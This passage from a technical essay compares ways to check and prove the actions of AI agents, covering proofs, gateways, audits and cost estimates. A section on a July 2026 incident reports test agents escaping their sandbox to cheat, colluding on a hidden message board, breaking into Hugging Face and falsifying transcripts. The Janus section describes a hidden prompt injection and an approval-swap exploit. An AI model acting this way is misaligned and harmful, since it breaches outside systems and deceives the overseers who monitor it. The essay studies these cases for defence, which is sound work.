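Even a check that must pass before each action can rely on outdated rules. When an operator withdraws a permission, other blockchains may keep accepting proofs based on the old rules until a set period ends. Shortening the period reduces this delay, but then valid proofs fail whenever the blockchains are slow to synchronise. In an emergency the operator can revoke everything at once, which also stops legitimate actions.

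As of August 2026, Fatonie and colleagues said the working version proved only that an action was on an approved list, and that nobody had audited it. It used a program built for that one policy instead of the general interpreter the draft requires. Their case for gating therefore rests on reasoning about irreversible harm, not on experience with a running system.

In *Trust Without Disclosure* (May 2026), engineers at American Express favour asynchronous proofs, which a prover makes before or after the agent acts. They say that proofs take seconds to minutes and often suit advance credential checks, batches for auditors and background compliance work better than real-time decisions. An agent negotiating a contract can make proofs between messages, but trading within milliseconds leaves no time for them.

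The article estimates "seconds to minutes" but gives no measurements of its own. Sable's 92.5 seconds fit that estimate, but it is too pessimistic for a simple limit, since Gopalakrishna's range proof takes 6.2 milliseconds. The two positions also differ less than they seem to, because a credential check in advance is a gate too. It adds no delay when the agent pays, provided that what it proved is still true. For example, an agent can prove in the morning that it may spend up to 500 euros per payment, but not that the afternoon's payments will stay within the daily budget.

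### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when their agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do so. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how far detection lagged behind:

| Date | Event |
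|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to shut down the affected system; testing resumes two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
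| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

The alert of 19 July came eight days after the agents first got in, and three days after the victim went public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident hadn't understood what the message board meant. The exposure calculation should therefore run until somebody stops the agent, not until the first alert.

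Some of the harm was repairable. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the weaknesses used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, and one agent had copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Unlike a stolen password, which becomes useless once it is replaced, code or data cannot be made private again after someone else has read it.

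In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so roughly 1% to 4% of them joined the attack, a far higher rate than the alerts from its coding sessions would have suggested.

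The violations were also concentrated in tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. A hundredfold change in v moves the break-even point by the same factor, so an estimate of v is valid only for the tasks and instructions it came from.

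METR's findings also bear on the quality of delayed checks. Agents had falsified some part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. The two statements may refer to different records, but METR's finding still matters to an auditor who works from an agent's own transcript. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They did not examine OpenAI's response or verify its report.

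An earlier check might have helped. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The company made both claims after the incident, and it had improved its monitoring with knowledge of what happened. The June alert also shows that staff can receive a warning and let the agents carry on.

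If the claim about monitoring is right, even a delayed check could have prevented the intrusion. The agents set up their new message board on 8 July, three days before they got into Hugging Face's systems. A nightly check that recognised the board as a violation would have caught it only after it was set up, but still in time to prevent everything that followed.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July. The example service makes about 417 payments an hour of 480 euros each, so a fault that sent them all to the wrong account would lose about 200,000 euros in that time.

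A proof of correct inference would not have flagged any of this. The agents' messages and commands came from the models that OpenAI had chosen to run, so the proofs would have verified. For these proofs v was zero, so they would not have been worth waiting for, however great the harm. A rule that agents may contact only approved systems addresses the actual violation, but something outside the agents' control has to enforce it. OpenAI already restricted the agents' internet access, and the agents got around the restriction.

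## Hybrid designs: what happens at once and what happens later

A provider that quietly serves a cheaper model is the reverse of the July intrusion: a proof of inference exposes it, while a rule about approved systems doesn't. An operator who worries about both needs both kinds of check, though not at the same moment or for the same actions. Hybrid designs tend to share a structure, which for the service with 10,000 actions a day would look like this:

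1. For every action, the runtime commits to the prompt, the output and the tool request before the request leaves.
2. A gateway checks every request against the operator's rules, which takes milliseconds.
3. The few actions that nobody can undo, say payments above 5,000 euros, also wait for a stronger check, such as a proof of the model's computation or a person's approval.
4. At night, an auditor checks a random sample of the rest.
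5. If somebody disputes an action, the operator proves that one in full.

The last step works only if the operator can still reproduce the action months later, so it has to keep the text and every version of the weights and software it served. The text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, one action fills 16 KB and a year of actions about 60 GB. A prover as fast as Solberg's can prove the whole action in a minute and a half, so the two sides don't need to find the disputed step by repeated halving.

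None of the designs below covers all five steps for a model as large as the one in the example.

### The record comes before the effect

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a program of the same name that sits between an agent and its tools, checks actions before they run and repairs failed tasks afterwards. Suppose the agent wants to pay the 480-euro invoice and then email the supplier. The agent first declares the facts of the payment, such as the amount and the account. Janus uses these facts and earlier entries in its log to decide whether to allow the payment, and writes the decision to disk in a signed hash chain before letting the payment proceed. It can hold an irreversible step in an outbox until the rest of the task has succeeded. If a later step fails, Janus undoes the earlier ones in reverse order, for example by requesting a refund. In one test with five loans, the notice to the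 customer failed after the money had moved, and Janus reversed all five payments.

Janus added a median delay of 5.4 milliseconds when it handled one action at a time, and 65.9 milliseconds when it handled 256 at once. Applying the rules took at most 0.02 milliseconds, and reading the log took most of the rest. Arslan also killed the log-writing process repeatedly over 72 hours, and it recovered 81,033 times without damage to the log.

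An auditor needs only the log and one public key to repeat every decision. Checking the signatures and hashes of 100 million entries took 254.5 seconds on a laptop. Arslan's loan tests produced about 16 entries per task, so checking a full day's log from the example service would take less than a second.

To see what the gate adds, Arslan gave a language model 50 invented loan applications and a lending limit of 5,000 euros. When the limit was in its instructions, the model declined every application above it, so Janus had nothing to block. When the limit was only in the policy, the model approved six loans above it. An agent without Janus paid all six, while the agent with Janus paid none. A three-line check of the amount would also have stopped these payments, as Arslan acknowledges, but it would have left no signed record of why.

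Janus checks only the amount the agent declares. In two stress tests with an approver that accepted everything, it paid seven loans whose declared amounts didn't match the applications. In one of them, an instruction hidden in the text made the model report 4,000 euros when the applicant wanted 40,000. These tests used a mode that relies on the agent's own software to respect a refusal. The stricter mode, in which Janus stands between the agent and the tool, has run only with scripted agents. Only Arslan has deployed the system.

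While designing the tests, Arslan found a flaw that matters for any hybrid. Janus had tied a person's approval to the attempt but not to the amount. An agent could request approval for a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while the request was pending, and then make the larger payment. The audit found nothing wrong because each record was correct on its own. Arslan fixed this, but later reviews found five ways around the fix. An operator who adds an approval or a proof to the third step should therefore tie it to the hash of the exact request.

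### Running the safe part of a plan

An agent often plans several steps ahead, and a checker can approve part of the plan. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to problems such as deciding which power stations to run. A trusted optimisation program, the solver, can find a safe action at every step, but it is slow, so a language model drafts the next few steps. The checker simulates the draft and cuts it off before the first step that would break a hard limit. It then runs the longest remaining piece that isn't too expensive. If no piece qualifies, the solver chooses the next step.

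A piece is cheap enough if its cost plus the estimated cost of everything after it exceeds the current estimate by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the current estimate is 100 and the tolerance is 2%. Three drafted steps cost 31 and leave an estimated 70, for a total of 101, which passes. Four steps cost 45 and leave an estimated 60, for a total of 105, which fails, so the checker runs three. A poor estimate can waste money, but it can't cause a violation, because the test for hard limits doesn't use it.

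With an 8-billion-parameter model as the drafter, the power scheduling ran 2.96 times as fast as with the solver alone, at 2.1% higher cost. In another test, a 12-billion-parameter model's plans for a battery broke the limits in 98% of runs without the checker and in none with it.

This is an ordinary simulation without cryptography, so a customer has to trust the operator's checker or run a copy of it. The method also needs an exact model of what each action does and a fallback that always offers a safe action. For the invoice service, the fallback might be to pay nothing and ask a person. When Zhou and colleagues tested an adversary that tried to break the limits at every step, no violation got through, but the solver had to handle every attempt. An attacker could similarly cause delays by flooding the service with suspicious invoices, which would push many payments into the slow check.

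### Attestation at once, disputes later

A payment could go out based on an attestation, with stronger checks later. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) run the model on a GPU in its protected mode. The hardware signs hashes of the question and the reply, and the customer gets a provisional result in about half a second. Anyone who can rerun the model may then dispute the result during a challenge window. The operator must also produce zero-knowledge proofs for about 1% of the results, chosen at random.

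The later checks are there in case the hardware fails. Someone who steals a signing key can forge attestations, but a challenger can still show that the result is wrong. Chan and colleagues also suggest varying the proof rate with the value at stake, from 0% for a one-cent query to 100% for a $1,000 trade.

The attestation identifies the program, but the signed data contains no hash of the weights, so the attestation shows which model ran only if the program checks the weights it loads.

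The authors work for DGrid AI, a company, and their results come from simulations. Some of their figures don't match their own formulas. At $45 per zero-knowledge proof, proving 1% of queries should add 45 cents to the average cost of a query, but they report a total of 7 cents. If each proof takes 1,200 seconds, the same rate should add 12 seconds to the average delay, but they report an average of 0.8 seconds. The published algorithm would cost less than the formulas suggest, because it proves only one reply from each selected batch. But with 100 replies in a batch and 1% of batches selected, only one reply in 10,000 would get a proof.

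Virani (2026), in *AZR*, a University of Colorado paper, turns the choice of check into a calculation. Each query gets a risk score

R = αV + βA + γD,

where V is the money at stake, A is how exposed the query is to attack, D is how sensitive the data is, and the other letters are weights. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and each factor runs from 0 to 1. A small invoice with V = 0.1, A = 0.5 and D = 0.3 scores 0.22. A large one with V = 0.9 and the same A and D scores 0.70. Thresholds then assign each query to attestation, to a challenge window or, for the highest scores, to a zero-knowledge proof.

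Virani reports that the average blockchain fee for BERT-Base, a small language model, is 61% lower than when every query gets a proof. The saving depends on the assumption that only a fifth of queries need one. Several of the figures are projections from earlier benchmarks, and Virani calls the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model indicative only.

The risk score has to come from data that an attacker can't easily influence, and Virani lists manipulation of the risk factors as an open problem. For payments, the runtime can take the amount from the tool request, which is safer than relying on a model's estimate of the risk. Adaptive verification also doesn't remove the work of making a model provable. For example, AZR requires every operator to use the same fixed-point number format, even for queries that never need a proof.

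### Sampling inside the proof

*FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by a single author from November 2026, avoids that requirement. It lets the operator serve the model in ordinary floating point and proves randomly chosen parts of the computation afterwards:

1. Before serving anyone, the operator commits to the weights, the hidden instructions, the rule for choosing tokens and the rounding errors that each operation may have.
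2. While the model writes a reply, the serving software records boundary values, which are the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step.
3. When the reply ends, the operator commits to these values.
4. A random challenge selects some blocks, each covering a small part of the computation for one token, and some of the generated tokens.
5. A background prover shows that the selected outputs follow from their recorded inputs within the permitted rounding, and that the selected tokens follow the rule.

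Suppose the exact result of a block is 3.005. If a 16-bit engine records 3, its error of 0.005 is within the roughly 0.012 that rounding allows, but a recorded value of 3.125 would be outside the limit. Each block starts from the engine's own recorded inputs, so small errors from earlier blocks don't add up. The proof also hides the weights and the operator's standing instructions, while Sable can't hide either.

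In the author's tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest blocks exceeded the limits. But PyTorch, the software behind many models, adds some partial sums in 16 bits by default. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 tested results from one model exceeded the limits, by up to 31 times. Correcting the number formats reduced throughput by 1% to 3%.

When the prover derives the challenge from its own hashes, the proof needs 315 draws, 105 from each of three groups: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the reply, and the generated tokens. The number per group comes from the retry formula for audits. With 2⁶⁴ attempts and a total permitted risk of 2⁻⁴⁰, detecting a group that is half bad takes 64 + 40 = 104 draws. Each group needs one more because other parts of the proof use up some of the permitted risk.

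With an outside seed, the customer or an auditor stores the operator's commitment before releasing a random number. For this design, the author allows for 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a risk of 2⁻²⁰, which gives 51 draws per group and 153 in total. Part of the saving comes from accepting a higher risk, because an outside seed with the original risk of 2⁻⁴⁰ would still require 213 draws.

By default, the proof tolerates bad computation in up to just under half of each group. Lowering this limit to 10% takes 2,073 draws and, by the author's estimate, 6.6 times as much proving. The default is enough to detect that a different model did most of the work, but offers little assurance about a single digit in a payment request.

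The author measured the first version on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Recording the boundary values cut throughput by 53% for a single request and by 85% for 32 requests at once. The author attributes most of this slowdown to the server stopping at every step to copy the values to main memory (about 0.82 MB per token). The proof of one 152-token text took 3,878 seconds, about 1,009 times as long as running the model.

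Even that ratio uses a slow baseline, a reference run that took 3.84 seconds to generate 126 tokens. On the same GPU, vLLM, a widely used serving program, generated about 350 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed, the reply would have taken 0.36 seconds and the ratio would have been more than 10,000.

A later version copies the values in the background. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the loss of throughput to between 1%, for a single short request, and 13%, for eight requests of 8,192 tokens each. The longer requests are closer to an agent's prompts. For the smaller model, a proof with 153 draws took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as the 5.54-second run. The author had changed the GPU, the number of draws and the proof system at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement. The proof for the 4-billion-parameter model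 used only six draws, and the author proved only some components of a 30-billion-parameter model.

The 152-token text involves more than 20,000 blocks, so the 210 draws that test computation select about 1% of them. Proving them still takes a lot of work because the proof must hide which blocks the challenge selected. It has to look up the weights without revealing where they are in the model, and leave enough room for any blocks the challenge could have selected. Much of this work doesn't depend on the length of the text, so longer texts should need less work per token. The author estimates that the proof for a 4,096-token text would be no larger than the one measured, but hasn't tested this.

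So far, proofs still take a lot of computing even with sampling inside them. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove all of a 4,096-token computation by a model more than 50 times as large, though it requires integer arithmetic and hides nothing. To keep the computing used for proving close to that used for serving, *FlashProve-Next* falls back on proving only 1% of the replies. Proving a reply takes 103 times as much computing as inference, so this roughly doubles the total.

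Storage is another reason to select replies quickly. The author's formula gives about 7.7 MB of boundary values per token for a model shaped like Qwen2.5-32B, or 32 GB for one action in the example. If the draw follows soon after each reply, the operator can delete the values for the 99% of replies that were not selected. If the draw waits until midnight, the operator has to store more than 300 TB.

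| Design | At once | Later | In a dispute | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | rule check and signed record | refunds and other repairs | an auditor repeats the decisions from the log | crashes, 50 invented loan applications |
| Certified Speculative Execution | check of each drafted step | nothing | no procedure | simulated energy systems |
| Optimistic TEE-Rollups | attestation | random proofs | search for the wrong step | simulation only |
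| AZR | risk score | depends on the score | only for some queries | small models, projections for larger ones |
| *FlashProve-Next* | recording and commitment | sampled proof | the customer already has the proof, if the reply was selected | full proofs up to 4 billion parameters |

### The bill for the example service

Suppose the service treats 1% of its actions as high-risk and waits for a Sable proof before each of them. An auditor then samples 2% of the other 9,900 actions, and the operator proves those overnight.

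| Check | Actions per day | Computing time | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry and spending-limit proof | 10,000 | 3 minutes on a processor | under 12 cents |
| Full proof before the action | 100 | 2.6 GPU-hours | $6.40 |
| Full proof for the audit | 198 | 5.1 GPU-hours | $12.70 |

The total is about 19 dollars a day, or 3% of the 640 dollars it would cost to prove every action separately. One GPU can do the work in less than eight hours. Each disputed action adds 6.4 cents. Proving the audited actions in batches of four would reduce the total to about 15 dollars.

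The table leaves out two costs. The auditor may draw any of the 10,000 actions, so all of them have to run on the slower integer model, which adds about $5.60 a day. The other cost is delay, which comes to $93 if a person whose time is worth $30 an hour waits for all 100 high-risk proofs.

An auditor with the weights can make the hybrid cheaper by rerunning the 198 sampled actions, for about 15 cents, instead of asking for proofs. The operator could then serve the ordinary model. When that model requests a high-risk payment, the runtime would run the same prompt through the integer model and go ahead with the proof only if the two requests match. It would send any mismatch to a person. This arrangement costs about $6.70 a day and avoids most of the accuracy loss. But somebody would have to rerun the model to settle a dispute about an ordinary action, because the operator could no longer produce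 a proof.

If 1% of the ordinary actions are bad, the 2% audit has an 86% chance of finding at least one that day. At that audit rate, the penalty would have to be at least 23,520 euros to deter the operator from diverting a single 480-euro payment. With a penalty of 10,000 euros, the audit rate would have to rise to about 4.6%, which would raise the daily cost to about 36 dollars.

### What still gets through

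- **A convincing forged invoice.** It passes the rule check, the proof and the audit if the amount is within the limit and the fraudster's account is on the approved list. A call to the supplier, on a number that the operator already had, might expose the fraud.
- **A single bad action in the ordinary group.** The audit misses it 49 times out of 50.
- **An action in the wrong risk group.** A threshold in euros treats a message as ordinary even if it contains a customer's medical records.
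- **Poor judgement that breaks no rule.** The agent might pay for goods that the customer didn't need, and every record of the payment would be in order.
- **Actions that bypass the gateway.** The auditor has nothing to draw, and a comparison with the bank's own list finds the payment only after it has gone out.
- **A secret model.** At 298 Sable proofs a day, anyone who collected them all could reconstruct the weights in about nine weeks.
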